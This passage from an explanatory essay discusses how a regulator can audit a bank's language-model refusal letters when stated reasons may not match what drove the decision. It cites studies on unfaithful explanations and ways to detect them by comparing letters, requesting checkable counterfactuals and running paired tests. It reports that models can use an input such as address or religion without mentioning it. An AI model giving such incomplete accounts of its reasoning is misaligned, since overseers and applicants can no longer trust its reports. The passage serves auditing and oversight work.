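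These results cast doubt on Anthropic's more optimistic account, though they may not hold for larger models. They suggest that the rebuilding score can't establish that a description means what it appears to mean. Until researchers have a better measure, they should treat a description of an internal state as a hypothesis and test it by changing that state.

### What an assessor can do with the text alone

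Suppose a regulator has 100 refusal letters written by a bank's language model but no access to the model. If one letter cites living in district A as the reason for refusal, the regulator has good reason to investigate. The other 99 letters, which don't mention the applicant's address, are much weaker evidence that address doesn't matter, because a model can use an input without citing it and training can suppress the mention. Mentioning a factor is therefore stronger evidence than omitting it, although a mention also needs testing.

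The regulator can't tell which letters are misleading by reading them one at a time. If the bank's model were as reliable as GPT-5.2 was in the study by Mayne and colleagues, about 8 of the 100 letters would lead every predictor to the wrong conclusion about a similar applicant. In initial experiments, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations tended to be more useful when models expressed more confidence in their answers, but this tendency would not identify the 8 letters.

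Comparing letters works better. In the example from Arcuschin and colleagues, each text is convincing alone, but the two treat the same ratio of debt to income in opposite ways, so the ratio could not have settled the decision. The regulator could sort the bank's letters by the reason given and look for applicants who had the same debts but got different results. This requires approval letters as well as refusals. Real applications are also rarely identical in every other respect, so a contradiction would usually prove only that the stated reason was incomplete.

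The regulator could also ask for letters that make a checkable prediction, such as "We would have approved the same application with debts below £5,000." A single query to the model would show whether that is true, whereas "Your debts were too high" commits the bank to very little. The bank should run the query before it sends the letter, because Mayne and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' own counterfactuals proved unreliable.

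Small influences are harder to detect, even with full access. Suppose the regulator submits 100 pairs of applications that differ only in religion, and the true effect is 3.7 percentage points, as it was for Claude Sonnet 4. About four decisions would change. Even if all four changes favoured the same group, the regulator couldn't rule out chance, because four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. Arcuschin and colleagues had a much larger sample of 2,500 applications, each in two versions.
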